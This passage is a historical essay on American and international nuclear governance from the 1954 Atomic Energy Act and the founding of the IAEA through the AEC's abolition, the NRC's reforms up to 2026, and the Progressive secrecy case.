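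Anyone who wanted to run a reactor needed a licence, which the Act required them to get in two steps. The AEC first granted a permit to build, if it was satisfied with the applicant and the general plan. It issued the operating licence only once the plant was finished and met the rules. A company could therefore start building before it had solved every safety problem, but it could lose its money if the AEC later refused the operating licence. Licences could run for up to forty years, and foreign-controlled companies could not hold them.

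The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 created two kinds of reactor licence. Section 103 covered commercial plants, but the AEC could use it only after finding in writing that a type of reactor was "of practical value". Section 104 covered medical and experimental reactors, and required the AEC to regulate them as lightly as safety and security allowed. The AEC made no such finding before Congress removed the requirement in 1970, so until then companies built large power stations under the rules for experimental reactors.

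The new Act's patent clauses were a compromise. The 1946 Act had banned patents on methods of making fissile material, and the new Act narrowed the ban to inventions useful only in weapons. Critics feared that the few firms with AEC contracts would use what they had learned at public expense to dominate the industry. Congress therefore let the AEC require the owners of important patents applied for before September 1959 to license them to others for a reasonable royalty. Inventions made under AEC contracts still normally belonged to the AEC.

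Sharing with other countries required a formal agreement under section 123. The foreign government had to guarantee that it would not use the material for weapons or pass it on without permission. The president had to find that the agreement would not create an unreasonable risk to American security, and the agreement then had to be before the Joint Committee for thirty days while Congress was in session. Under section 144, the AEC could share secret information on reactors and other civilian uses. The Defense Department could tell allies enough about the weapons to train troops and make plans, but could not reveal their design.

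### Promoter and regulator

The Act gave the AEC the job of both encouraging a private nuclear industry and protecting the public from it. Combining the two was practical because nearly everyone in the United States who understood reactors worked for the AEC or its contractors, and a separate regulator would have had to hire from the same small group. There was also very little to regulate in 1954.

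Early in 1955 the AEC invited companies to build demonstration plants. It offered free research in its laboratories, waived fuel-leasing charges for several years, and paid for some of the development work. It then had to judge the safety of the plants it had persuaded companies to build.

The first serious conflict came over a reactor at Lagoona Beach, Michigan, about thirty miles from Detroit. In January 1956 a group of companies led by Detroit Edison applied to build it. The reactor was a fast breeder, a type designed to make more fissile material than it uses, and a small, similar government reactor had partly melted two months earlier. On 6 June the AEC's own committee of safety experts advised that there was not enough information to be sure the plant could run there without danger to the public.

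The AEC kept the report from the public and granted a construction permit on 4 August, reasoning that the company could settle the remaining questions before it applied to operate. Thomas Murray, a commissioner who disagreed, had told Congress about the experts' advice, and the United Auto Workers led a legal challenge to the permit. The AEC's reasoning was consistent with the two-step procedure, and the Supreme Court upheld the permit in 1961. Withholding the report is harder to defend, because it kept people near the site from learning that the government's own experts had doubts, at a time when the AEC was eager to show that private industry could build reactors.

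Congress left the AEC in charge of both promoting and regulating nuclear power but made regulation more open. In 1957 it gave the AEC's reactor safety committee a basis in law, ordered that the committee's reports on reactor applications be published, and required a public hearing before each construction permit for a power reactor.

### The Price-Anderson Act

These reforms were part of the Price-Anderson Act, which Eisenhower signed on 2 September 1957. The act was mainly about insurance. A reactor accident might cost far more than any company could pay, and insurers had no record of accidents on which to base their prices. Even by pooling, they could offer at most $60 million for each plant, more than they had ever put at risk on a single site. Manufacturers told Congress that they would not keep building reactors without more protection.

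In March 1957 Brookhaven National Laboratory published a study that the AEC had requested, *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*. In the study's worst case, an accident at a large reactor thirty miles from a big city would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do $7 billion of property damage. The experts Brookhaven consulted thought a major accident very unlikely. Their guesses ranged from one chance in 100,000 to one in a billion for each reactor each year.

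Under the Act, the operator of a large power reactor had to buy all the private insurance available, at first $60 million. The government would pay the next $500 million of claims. Nobody, including the reactor's manufacturer, was liable for anything above the total of $560 million, which was 8 per cent of the property damage in Brookhaven's worst case.

In return, an operator paid the government $30 a year for every thousand kilowatts of heat that its reactor could produce. A reactor of 500,000 kilowatts, the size in the Brookhaven study, paid $15,000 a year. If the yearly chance of an accident that used up the whole $500 million was one in 100,000, the government's expected cost was $5,000 a year, so the fee was high enough by the experts' guesses. But insurers had declined to sell such cover at any price because they did not trust those guesses. The government took on that uncertainty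 for the industry, and people living near a reactor bore the risk of losses above the limit. Congress applied the scheme to licences issued in the next ten years and expected private insurers to have enough experience to take over by then.

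## Atoms for Peace and the founding of the IAEA, 1953 to 1957

In October 1956, seven years after talks in the UNAEC had stopped, 81 states approved the Statute of the IAEA. They included the United States and the Soviet Union, which had never settled their dispute over the Baruch Plan. The agency did not restrict the two countries' weapons or bomb factories, although the idea for it had started as a plan to shrink their stocks of bomb material. A country could also join without admitting inspectors.

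### Eisenhower's speech

In April 1952 Acheson appointed a panel under Oppenheimer to advise on what the government should tell the public about the arms race. According to Fischer's *History of the International Atomic Energy Agency*, the panel mainly feared that the Soviet Union would soon have enough bombs and bombers to destroy 100 key industrial targets in American cities. The panel urged the president to speak frankly about the danger. It also wanted the two countries to limit their forces so that neither had to fear a sudden knockout blow.

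Eisenhower took office in January 1953, and Stalin died that March. In August the Soviet Union tested what American officials took to be a hydrogen bomb. Eisenhower asked his speechwriter, C. D. Jackson, to turn the panel's message into a speech, but the first drafts described little except atomic catastrophe. In September Eisenhower had a more hopeful idea, a common pool of fissile material drawn from the stocks of the countries that had bombs.

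Eisenhower proposed an international atomic energy agency to the UN General Assembly on 8 December 1953, in the speech known as "Atoms for Peace". The governments "principally involved" would give the agency some of their natural uranium and fissile material. The agency would store and guard the material and find peaceful uses for it, especially generating electricity in countries short of power. He said the plan could begin without the mutual suspicion that came with any attempt at worldwide inspection. He also told the delegates that atomic power was "here-now-today", a claim that was premature by about a decade.

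Fischer thinks Eisenhower aimed for disarmament but expected it to be very gradual. There were other reasons for the proposal. American companies had begun to fear losing sales to the British and Canadians. Secrecy was also failing. Norway and the Netherlands had taken no part in the Manhattan Project, yet they had been running a joint reactor since 1951. Senator John Pastore made the Cold War case for helping Asian countries that lacked power, warning that "we shall have lost the battle" if the Soviet Union brought them atomic energy first.

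It is hard to say how much disarmament mattered to the administration as a whole. In the same months it adopted "massive retaliation", under which it might answer even a conventional attack with nuclear weapons. In a note of 1 May 1954, it told the Soviet government that the agency was "not intended as a measure for the control of atomic weapons". Bechhoefer and Stein, who had both worked on the American side of the negotiations, quote the note in *Atoms for Peace* (1957). It may have been partly tactical, because Moscow was then insisting that a ban on weapons come first.

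### The fuel bank

The bank was supposed to draw down both stockpiles until neither country could destroy the other in a surprise attack. But equal contributions would have raised the ratio of American to Soviet warheads. Fischer puts the American arsenal at 1,200 warheads in 1952 and the Soviet one at 50, a ratio of 24 to 1. If each side had handed over the material for 40 warheads, the United States would have had enough left for 1,160 and the Soviet Union for 10, a ratio of 116 to 1. If the Americans had given three times as much as the Soviet Union, the ratio would still have risen, to 108 to 1. It would have fallen only if they had given more than 24 times as much.

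New production was another problem, because a government could hand over some uranium and then make more to replace it. Fischer, in *Looking back*, notes that the plan was eventually to include a freeze on new production, which the agency would monitor. Monitoring a freeze would have meant inspecting enrichment plants and reactors, which Eisenhower had hoped to avoid. The bank could have opened before any inspections began, but it needed them to bring about disarmament.

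The pledges were small or came with conditions. The Soviet Union offered 50 kilograms of U-235 and Britain 20. The United States offered 5,000 kilograms and promised to match whatever other members gave before July 1960. On paper, the United States was giving up 100 times as much as the Soviet Union, enough to narrow the gap between them. But the American uranium came from 20,000 kilograms that the government had already set aside for peaceful use by friendly countries, and the United States would hand it over only as the agency approved projects. Fischer calls the bank a "technical fix" that could not work until both governments had decided to reduce their arsenals. By 1960 the United States had 18,700 warheads and the Soviet Union 1,700.

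### The Soviet objection and its reversal

On 19 March 1954 the State Department gave the Soviet ambassador, Georgy Zarubin, an outline of the agency. The Soviets replied in April, repeating their old demand for a ban on atomic weapons and pointing out that a country could use peaceful atomic energy to make more material for weapons. Molotov, the Soviet foreign minister, was right about this, because power reactors make plutonium. Gerard Smith, an American official, later recalled having to explain to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles that Molotov understood the matter better than Dulles did. When the Soviets asked how the Americans would stop bomb material from spreading, the Americans could answer only that "ways could be found".

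The United States announced that it would create the agency with or without the Soviet Union. However, the purpose of locking up uranium was to reduce both sides' stocks, so there was no point in the United States doing it alone. In November 1954 Henry Cabot Lodge, the American delegate to the United Nations, suggested that the agency might act as a clearing house, arranging transfers between countries without holding the material itself. That December, the General Assembly unanimously endorsed creating the agency.

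Soviet policy changed in steps. In September 1954 Moscow agreed to discuss peaceful uses separately from disarmament. On 18 July 1955 it agreed to join the negotiations and promised its 50 kilograms. That October it accepted the Western draft of the Statute as a basis for discussion and called for inspectors who would show "due regard" for the sovereign rights of the countries they visited.

Bechhoefer and Stein suggest that talks between experts in Geneva in August 1955 may have softened the Soviet view of safeguards, but the talks came too late to explain the Soviet decision to join the agency. Fischer gives more weight to the change of leadership and thinks such an agreement would have been inconceivable in Stalin's last years. Staying out would also have left the United States to run the agency alone, at a time when both it and the Soviet Union were offering reactors to win friends in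 Asia and elsewhere.

The most important reason is probably that joining would require so little of the Soviet Union. The American plan of 1946 would have opened Soviet territory and taken over Soviet plants. Under the new draft, inspectors would go only to countries that received the agency's help, and the Soviet Union was not going to ask for any. Neither superpower therefore had to worry about what inspectors might learn, the problem that Coe and Vaynman describe.

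### Eight states, then twelve

Britain wrote the first draft of the agency's Statute in December 1954, and the United States revised it. Early in 1955 the two countries began negotiating in Washington with France, Canada, Australia, South Africa, Belgium and Portugal. Most of the group were included because they produced uranium, which people still expected to be scarce. The group planned to agree on the Statute among themselves, set up the agency and then invite everyone else.

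Their draft of August 1955 went to 84 states, and many of the poorer ones objected to being left out of the drafting. The group therefore added Brazil, India, the Soviet Union and Czechoslovakia, and the twelve met from 27 February to 18 April 1956. Their new draft gave the agency three organs: a General Conference of all members, a much smaller Board of Governors, and a staff under a Director General. Unusually for an international body, the Board held most of the power. It would approve projects, appoint inspectors and judge whether a country had broken its promises. The General Conference could approve the budget or send it back, but could not rewrite it.

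The Statute lets the agency act as either a bank or a clearing house. It must accept any fissile material a member offers, subject to terms, although the Board can limit how much natural uranium it takes. The agency may build and guard stores, but must not let too much fissile material collect in one country or region. The consultants of 1946 had similarly wanted to spread plants around the world. Bechhoefer and Stein suggested putting the agency's stores on an island, where the guards could dump the material into the sea if somebody tried to seize it.

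### Seats on the Board

Everyone expected the Board of Governors to be important, so the twelve negotiating countries argued longest about its membership. They considered weighting votes by contributions, but could not agree on how to value different materials. They also rejected naming permanent members, because nobody knew which countries would lead the field twenty years later.

India found a formula that divided the world into eight regions. The Board would have 23 members, chosen as follows:

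- **Five leaders.** The five members most advanced in atomic technology had seats wherever they were. In 1956 these were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and Canada.
- **Five regional leaders.** The first five came from only three regions, so the most advanced member in each of the other five also had a seat. The negotiators had Brazil, India, South Africa, Japan and Australia in mind.
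- **Three rotating seats.** Belgium alternated with Portugal and Czechoslovakia with Poland, as uranium producers. Four Nordic countries took turns as suppliers of technical assistance.
- **Ten elected members.** The General Conference chose these for two years, with seven of the seats tied to particular regions.

The formula favored the twelve states that negotiated it. Nine could expect to sit on the Board continuously and the other three every second year. At the conference that followed, Egypt, Ethiopia, Indonesia and Syria proposed an amendment to give Africa and the Middle East more seats, but it failed on a vote of 26 to 26 with 18 abstentions. As concessions to the critics, members could review the whole Statute after about five years, and all six elected places on the commission preparing the agency's first meetings went to Asian, African and Latin American countries.

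### India's objections to safeguards

The conference on the Statute opened at UN headquarters in New York on 20 September 1956. Bechhoefer and Stein estimate that safeguards took up about half of its debates. The main safeguards provision was Article XII, which the Americans had modelled on the agreements they were already making with individual countries. The agency could examine the design of a reactor, require records and reports, approve the method for extracting plutonium from used fuel, and send inspectors with access "at all times to all places and data" relevant to the safeguarded material. It could use these powers only on projects it assisted or where governments asked it to.

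India had three objections. First, it wanted each agreement to define its own safeguards, so that some could be weaker than those in Article XII. It did not put this to a vote. It had already secured a phrase in the twelve-nation draft that limited the agency's rights to those "relevant to the project or arrangement".

Second, India wanted inspectors to account only for the fissile material the agency had supplied, leaving out natural uranium and any plutonium made from it. France supported India on natural uranium. India planned to run a reactor on natural uranium, and argued that the rule was unfair because countries with their own deposits would never have to submit to it. The complaint was reasonable, but the change would have let a country receive natural uranium from the agency, turn some of it into plutonium in a reactor, and account for neither. The conference kept natural uranium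 under safeguards.

The third objection was to a clause that let the agency control the plutonium a reactor produced. The physicist Homi Bhabha, who spoke for India, complained that it would allow "23 gentlemen in Vienna" to dominate any country that took their help. The Americans did not want stocks of plutonium piling up around the world, since there was little peaceful use for it yet. The French and Swiss delegations found a compromise. A country could keep, under continued inspection, as much plutonium as it needed for research or for reactors it was running or building. It had to deposit the rest with the agency, which would return it when the country had a use for it.

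India also pointed out that the agency's help could free a country's own uranium for bombs, which inspectors could not prevent. If a country had 100 tonnes of uranium and needed 40 for its power reactors, and the agency supplied those 40, the country could use all 100 of its own tonnes for bombs instead of 60. Inspectors tracking the agency's uranium would find nothing wrong. India suggested that countries with military programmes should get no help at all. France instead wanted to define "military purpose" so narrowly that it would not cover a nuclear submarine's engine. The conference left the term undefined, so the Board would have to decide what it meant.

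The Soviet delegate still said that inspection infringed the sovereignty of the countries receiving help, and that their promises and reports should be enough. He added that safeguards would be meaningful only if the suppliers accepted them too and nuclear weapons were banned. The Soviet Union voted for the Statute anyway.

Thailand proposed that a state could also ask the agency to safeguard any of its own atomic activities. According to Fischer, some delegates thought this naive because they could not imagine a government asking to be inspected, and the drafting committee did not bother to specify who would pay. The conference accepted the clause. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union supported it but did not indicate that they would put their own programmes under inspection.

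The conference approved the whole Statute on 23 October 1956. Seventy states signed it three days later, and the remaining signatures followed within three months. It entered into force on 29 July 1957, when 26 states had ratified it.

### The agency and the Atomic Development Authority

The IAEA's Statute leaves nuclear plants under national control and relies on inspection, an approach that the American plan of 1946 had rejected as unsafe. The table compares the Statute with that plan. Its entry on sanctions uses Baruch's version of the Authority.

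| Subject | Atomic Development Authority, proposed 1946 | IAEA Statute, approved 1956 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ownership | Would own or control uranium and thorium deposits, and own dangerous plants and all fissile material | Members keep their plants and materials; the agency may store what they offer and acquire facilities of its own |
| Inspection | Mostly part of surveying ore and running plants, with searches for secret mining | Wide access, but only to projects the agency assists or activities that governments ask it to cover |
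| Sanctions | Penalties for five offences, with no veto for violators | Board can stop aid, ask for materials back, seek suspension of membership and report to the UN; the veto remains in the Security Council |
| Great powers' weapons | All would go in stages, and only the Authority could study atomic explosives | No authority over them |
| Duties that come with membership | Give up all dangerous national activities | Pay a share of the budget and provide information that the member itself thinks helpful |

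A country that broke a safeguards agreement could lose its supplies and its reputation. The agency could demand its uranium back, but Bechhoefer and Stein point out that recovering it would depend on the country's cooperation. If the case went to the Security Council, a permanent member could veto action against itself or an ally. Baruch's plan would have ruled out such a veto.

### What the agency could do in October 1957

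The first General Conference opened in a Vienna concert hall on 1 October 1957. Three days later the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, and the Soviet delegate told the meeting. Many delegates had expected the first Director General to be a scientist from a neutral country, and had heard Harry Brynielsson, the head of Sweden's atomic energy company, mentioned for the post. The United States insisted on Sterling Cole, a Republican congressman who had chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. The Soviet Union recorded its preference for a candidate from a neutral country but did not force a vote, apparently in return for a Czechoslovak chairman of the Board.

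Fischer was on the staff that prepared this meeting. He lists four tasks that Eisenhower intended for the agency and finds that by 1957 it had no prospect of doing any of them soon.

- **Reducing the stockpiles.** Both superpowers were building weapons as fast as they could, and the agency had only their pledges of uranium.
- **Supplying fuel for power stations.** Nuclear power could not yet compete on price, and uranium had become plentiful, so there would have been few customers.
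- **Applying safeguards.** The agency had "no safeguards and nothing to safeguard", and this remained true for several more years.
- **Sharing secret technology.** The United Nations had already done this at a conference in Geneva in August 1955, with about 1,500 delegates and more than 1,000 papers. France went as far as publishing how to extract plutonium from used fuel. Of the main technologies apart from the bomb itself, only enrichment stayed secret.

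Article XII gave the agency safeguards powers but did not say how inspectors should measure uranium in a particular plant or how often they should visit. Somebody had to write those rules, and the Board had to approve them. Bechhoefer and Stein saw a circular problem. The agency could not help build power stations until the safeguards were ready, but the details of the safeguards depended on the kind of stations it would help build.

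The agency could still train people, publish information, hold scientific meetings and start work on safety standards. It also promoted the use of radioactive isotopes in medicine and farming. This work was useful, but in Fischer's view it was hardly the reason governments had set up the agency. The agency's regular budget for 1958 was about $3.5 million, with a target of another $250,000 in voluntary contributions for fellowships.

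The Board spent much of 1958 on Cold War disputes, such as which government should represent China. It met six or seven times that year, usually for a week. Ralph Bunche, a senior UN official, said after a visit that the Cold War was fiercer in the agency's boardroom than at the United Nations.

### The American agreements and Euratom

While diplomats were negotiating the Statute, the United States was supplying countries directly. The 1954 Act had made this legal, and Turkey signed the first agreement under it in May 1955. By October 1956 the United States had negotiated 41 agreements with 39 countries, 34 for research reactors and seven for power reactors.

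A country that wanted a reactor had good reasons to approach the United States before the IAEA. In its agreements, the United States generally promised fuel for at least five years, and in November 1956 the AEC said it was prepared to supply it for more than ten. Under the IAEA's Statute, members initially made material available to the agency for one year unless the Board decided otherwise, which was too short to be much use to anyone planning a power station. Many members of Congress also preferred direct sales because they let the United States choose its customers. These members did not want American uranium to reach the Soviet Union's allies through an agency to which both sides belonged.

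The American agreements came with safeguards, and American inspectors had much the same access as Article XII would give the agency's inspectors. Bechhoefer and Stein thought some countries might prefer international inspectors to American ones. From the middle of 1956, new agreements required both governments to discuss transferring inspections to the agency once it existed, but did not require the transfer itself.

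The Soviet Union sent no inspectors to the countries it supplied, but it required them to promise peaceful use and return their used fuel. The fuel requirement was strict, because if a country sent all of it back, it had nothing from which to extract plutonium.

In Western Europe, the European Atomic Energy Community (Euratom) took over much of the work expected of the IAEA. France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium, the Netherlands and Luxembourg signed its founding treaty on 25 March 1957, and the treaty took effect on 1 January 1958. The Suez crisis of 1956 had made these countries anxious about oil, and a committee of three advisers set them a target of 15,000 megawatts of nuclear power by 1967. In August 1958 the US Congress approved a joint programme under which the United States would supply enriched fuel for new power stations in the six countries.

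Euratom had its own inspectors, whose powers were defined in nearly the same words as the IAEA's. American negotiators had encouraged this because they wanted European safeguards to match their own. The United States then agreed that Euratom would inspect American-supplied material, which left a large group of industrial countries outside IAEA inspection. Euratom's six member countries were inspecting themselves, which was a weakness, but Fischer notes that Euratom had a working system while the IAEA was still struggling to design one.

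### Control or promotion

Leonard Beaton, a British writer on strategy, wondered in 1966 why countries with nuclear weapons had tried to spread the industry needed to make them, believing this would make the world safer. He thought only a social psychologist could explain it. American officials had seen the problem ten years earlier. Fischer quotes the AEC's official history, which calls the promotion and control of atomic energy "contradictory" because success at one tended to hurt the other.

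While the AEC prepared for the 1956 conference, its staff doubted that safeguards could work. They looked into "spiking" nuclear material with something highly radioactive to make it easier to track, but this proved impractical. One task force estimated that a single moderate-sized chemical plant would need 40 full-time inspectors. John Hall, who ran the commission's international work, considered whether the United States should give up Atoms for Peace and concluded that it should not, because withdrawing would embarrass the president and leave the market to suppliers who cared less about where the material went.

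Fischer defends the policy along similar lines, arguing that the technology was bound to spread, that the United States could only choose whether controls went with it, and that no other country showed any interest in leading on controls. He had spent much of his career at the IAEA, which published his history, so his defence deserves more caution than his blunt account of the agency's early failure. But the facts support part of it. Britain and the Soviet Union had built bombs without any such programme, and several other countries had reactors or were building them. After Suez, France decided to speed up its weapons programme and to provide Israel with a reactor and the technology to extract plutonium. An American refusal to sell research reactors would not have prevented that.

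The argument is weaker about timing. A country might have learned to build and run a reactor eventually, but it could do so much sooner with American training, equipment and fuel. Some of the fuel was also suitable for a bomb, such as the 90 per cent U-235 uranium that the United States later supplied to a South African research reactor. But most of the early agreements covered only research reactors, and many of these were too small to make much plutonium. By 1957 the programme had probably done more to spread skills and expectations than to spread material for weapons.

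When the IAEA opened, it had supplied almost nothing, controlled nothing, and had little responsibility for the spread of nuclear technology up to then, although critics often treat it and Atoms for Peace as the same thing. Its negotiators had persuaded both superpowers and most other governments to agree that a country receiving nuclear help could be required to let in international inspectors, which the UNAEC never managed to do. To get this agreement, they exempted the suppliers from inspection, along with everything a country did on its own.

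## What became of the American institutions, 1957 to 2026

By the end of 1977 Congress had abolished both the AEC and the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Other bodies took over most of their work. The Restricted Data classification and the president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons are still in place in 2026.

The government's monopoly on owning fissile material ended first, in 1964, when Congress let private companies own it. From the middle of 1973, power companies had to own their fuel instead of leasing it. The government remained the only American enricher of uranium until 1998, when it sold the corporation that ran the business. It still controls fissile material by requiring companies to have a licence to hold it.

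President Johnson transferred the last finished weapons in the AEC's custody to the armed forces in 1967, but a civilian agency still makes nuclear weapons. Since 2000 that agency has been the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the Department of Energy.

### The attack on the AEC

In 1954 Congress told the AEC both to promote nuclear power and to police its safety. *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010) finds that the AEC put its military and promotional duties first, and so gradually lost the public's trust on safety. The dispute over the breeder reactor near Detroit was an early example. According to the Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2025), the AEC withheld its experts' doubts from the governor of Michigan and the Joint Committee, and AEC chairman Lewis Strauss attended the groundbreaking while the application was still under review.

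This did the AEC limited harm while there were few reactors. In the second half of the 1960s power companies ordered dozens of much larger ones, and many more people lived near a proposed site. In 1969 John Gofman and Arthur Tamplin, of the AEC's own Livermore laboratory, argued that if everyone in the country received the permitted dose of radiation, thousands more people would die of cancer each year. The AEC replied that hardly anybody would receive that much, but in 1971 it proposed far stricter limits for power stations.

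That July a federal appeals court ruled that the AEC was misapplying a new law that made agencies study the environmental effects of their decisions. The AEC's licensing boards did not have to consider environmental questions unless somebody raised them, which the court said "makes a mockery of the Act".

The most damaging dispute was about emergency cooling. If a large pipe breaks, a reactor loses the water that cools its fuel, and pumps must force in more before the fuel melts. In small-scale tests in Idaho, most of the emergency water ran out through the break. The AEC held hearings on its cooling rules between January 1972 and July 1973, and engineers from its own laboratories testified that they doubted the rules were adequate. The tests showed that the AEC had licensed large reactors before it knew whether emergency cooling would work, though they did not prove that a full-sized system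 would fail.

### Why Congress acted in 1974

Energy policy explains the timing better than the critics' complaints, which had gone on for years. In June 1973 President Nixon proposed bringing the government's scattered energy research into one agency. The AEC's laboratories would be the largest part of it. That left the AEC's regulators, for whom Nixon wanted a separate commission. The Arab oil embargo began that October and made an energy agency seem urgent, though Congress took another year to act. A U.S. Senate report gives the reorganisation's two purposes as bringing energy research together and improving nuclear regulation.

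By then supporters of nuclear power also wanted to split the AEC, according to the NRC's own history of how it was created as a separate regulator. They had reason to hope that the public would trust such a regulator more. The White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510* (1974), a memorandum to President Ford, names Chet Holifield as the bill's sponsor. Holifield had sat on the Joint Committee since 1946, had long pressed for more reactors, and chaired the House committee that handled the bill. The safety critics probably could not have abolished the AEC without people like him.

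In the *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (U.S. Congress, 1974), Congress found it "in the public interest" to separate licensing from the AEC's other work. Ford signed the act on 11 October 1974. *Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) dates the start of the AEC's two successors to 19 January 1975. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) took over licensing, and the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) took over the laboratories, weapons work and promotion of nuclear energy. ERDA became part of the new Department of Energy on 1 October 1977.

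### The end of the Joint Committee

The Joint Committee had become much stronger than the 1946 Act made it. The Congressional Research Service's *9/11 Commission Recommendations* describes how the committee was fairly passive until late 1949 and then gained powers. From 1951 the AEC had to submit certain decisions to the committee and wait thirty days before acting. By 1963 the AEC needed the committee's approval for every programme. When the House and Senate passed different versions of an atomic bill, the committee's own members met to reconcile them. Other committees could not easily object, because they had no access to Restricted Data.

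The members of the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy shared the goal of developing nuclear power. They quarrelled with Strauss over his secrecy, but in 1956 two of them wanted to make the AEC build six pilot power plants because they thought it was moving too slowly. The committee was therefore better at forcing the AEC to disclose information than at slowing it down. Representative Craig Hosmer, a member, complained in 1960 of a "shadowy and blurred understanding" about which of the two bodies decided what.

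The safety disputes that hurt the AEC also divided the Joint Committee in the early 1970s. In October 1974 the House gave another committee oversight of civilian nuclear power, and three months later the AEC, which the Joint Committee existed to supervise, ceased to exist. Holifield and Hosmer left Congress at about the same time, and Senator John Pastore, the last chairman, left at the end of 1976. That December the campaign group Common Cause called the committee a "huckster for the nuclear power industry". In January 1977 the House took away its power over legislation, and in August both houses voted to abolish the committee.

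*Public Law 95-110* (U.S. Congress, 1977), which abolished the Joint Committee, preserved the requirement to keep Congress "fully and currently informed". The Department of Energy and the NRC must now inform whichever ordinary committees cover their work. Congress lost the one committee that could follow the whole subject, but members who opposed nuclear power no longer had to go through its supporters. In 2004 the commission on the attacks of 11 September 2001 suggested the Joint Committee as a model for overseeing intelligence, but Congress did not adopt the idea.

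### The Nuclear Regulatory Commission

An NRC (2014) blog post credits the separation with making oversight of the industry credible. But the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, Pennsylvania, in 1979 showed that the separation did not guarantee good regulation. It also left the NRC with few supporters, because the industry thought the agency slow and opponents of nuclear power thought it weak. *Regulating Change and Changing Regulation*, by Longstreth, Saunders and colleagues, describes a "near-death experience" in the 1990s, when Congress threatened deep cuts. In 2000 the NRC introduced its first comprehensive system of inspection based on risk and performance, according to the policy group EIRP (2026). Congress then raised the NRC's budget by two-thirds to prepare for a wave of reactor applications, most of which never came.

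The ADVANCE Act of July 2024 directed the NRC to regulate more efficiently. It also lowered some licensing fees and offered prizes for new technology (Broadband Breakfast, *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Overhauls Licensing Framework*, 2026). The Act required the NRC to rewrite its mission statement, which since January 2025 has included the phrase "enabling the safe and secure use and deployment" of nuclear energy.

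President Trump went further with executive orders on 23 May 2025. According to NBC Los Angeles' *Trump signs orders to overhaul Nuclear Regulatory Commission, speed reactor deployment*, the NRC must decide on reactor licences within 18 months, and the Departments of Energy and Defense can authorise reactors on federal land without a direct NRC role. The White House said the orders would not remove any commissioner. Three weeks later Trump dismissed one, Christopher Hanson, who said there had been no cause. The law allows a president to remove a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance, the same wording that protected the AEC's commissioners in 1946.

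Mondaq's *Ordering The Reform Of The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (Trump EO Tracker)* gives the NRC's deadlines as nine months to propose new rules and eighteen to finish them, which put the end date at 23 November 2026. The main results so far are these:

- In March 2026 the NRC approved an optional licensing route for new kinds of reactor, known as Part 53. Campbell (2026), in *Navigating Nuclear*, notes that the final text drops a requirement to keep the public's radiation doses "as low as is reasonably achievable" and refers to the NRC's general radiation rules instead.
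- In October it let applicants reuse test data from Energy and Defense Department reactors. ExecutiveGov's *NRC Finalizes Rule on DOE, DOW Reactor Demonstration Data* reports that they must still identify every difference that could affect safety.
- On 3 November it published new rules for contested licensing hearings, with strict deadlines. The National Law Review's *Navigating Nuclear* (2026) reports that the NRC gave up a plan to restrict representation by people who are not lawyers.
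- On 17 November it narrowed the work of its reactor safety committee, the body whose doubts the AEC had kept quiet in 1956. The committee will concentrate on issues that are "novel or noteworthy" and will stop its regular reviews of the NRC's safety research. The Vanguard USA's *NRC Narrows ACRS Reviews, Sets a Seven-Member Minimum* (2026) gives the starting date as 1 February 2027, unless serious objections arrive first.

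The last change shows that a statute only partly protects an institution. Congress wrote the safety committee into law in 1957, so the president could not abolish it by order, but he could tell the NRC to cut it to the minimum the law requires.

The rule on test data comes closest to reviving the AEC's old conflict. The Department of Energy promotes reactors, and it can now judge the safety of one on its own land and pass the evidence to the NRC. FedScoop's *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* reports that critics feared secrecy restrictions on some of the data would weaken independent civilian oversight. The NRC answered that it would still review every application itself. That is an improvement on 1956, when no separate body could make such a promise about the AEC's work. But good reviews depend on experienced staff, and in May 2026 NRC commissioner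 Bradley Crowell told Congress that the agency was losing its most experienced people. The White House has proposed cutting nearly 200 more jobs.

### The *Progressive* case

In 1978 *The Progressive*, a left-wing monthly magazine, asked the journalist Howard Morland to write about secrecy in the nuclear weapons industry. Morland had taken five undergraduate courses in physics and chemistry and had never held a security clearance. For six months he visited weapons plants, with the Department of Energy's permission, and interviewed people who worked there. He worked out in outline how a hydrogen bomb works. A reviewer passed a draft to a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who sent it to the department. In March 1979 the government asked a federal court to stop publication.

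The government argued that the article was Restricted Data whatever its source, and that the Atomic Energy Act let a court forbid its release. The magazine replied that Morland had used public information, and that the First Amendment barred a court from stopping its publication. Judge Robert Warren granted a preliminary injunction, reasoning that a mistaken ruling against the government "could pave the way for thermonuclear annihilation". The injunction blocked the article while the case continued but did not settle whether the born-secret doctrine was constitutional.

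Over the next six months the secret leaked from several places. A researcher found two detailed weapons reports on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, and the government said it had put them there by mistake. Scientists at another government laboratory complained that official statements in the case had confirmed that Morland's design was largely right. Then Chuck Hansen, a programmer who collected information on nuclear weapons as a hobby, described his own version of the design in a letter to a senator. A newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed the letter on 16 September.

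The government dropped the case because there was no longer anything to protect, so the appeals court never ruled on the doctrine. This may have suited the government, which kept a power that judges might have taken away. *The Progressive* ran the article in November, and in 1980 the Justice Department said it would not prosecute anyone over the affair.

The definition of Restricted Data is still broadly the same as in 1946. In 2001 the Department of Energy applied it to a private Australian company's method of enriching uranium with lasers, the first publicly known use of the law to classify privately developed technology. The company was cooperating with the government, so the case did not test the doctrine either, and a physicist like the imaginary one of 1947 still could not be sure whether she was allowed to publish.

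The law still makes secrecy the default, but officials have released a great deal of information, including the size of the stockpile, which the Defense Department announced in 2010 as 5,113 warheads.

### Price-Anderson after 1957

Congress had hoped that private insurers would replace the government cover provided under the Price-Anderson Act. They did not, so Congress renewed the scheme in 1965. In 1975 it started to replace the government's money with the industry's. If an accident used up the insurance at one plant, operators would owe up to $5 million for each large reactor in the country. In 1982 there were 80 such reactors, so the industry could owe up to $400 million. Together with $160 million of private insurance, this covered the original limit of $560 million, and the government's share for commercial power stations fell to zero.

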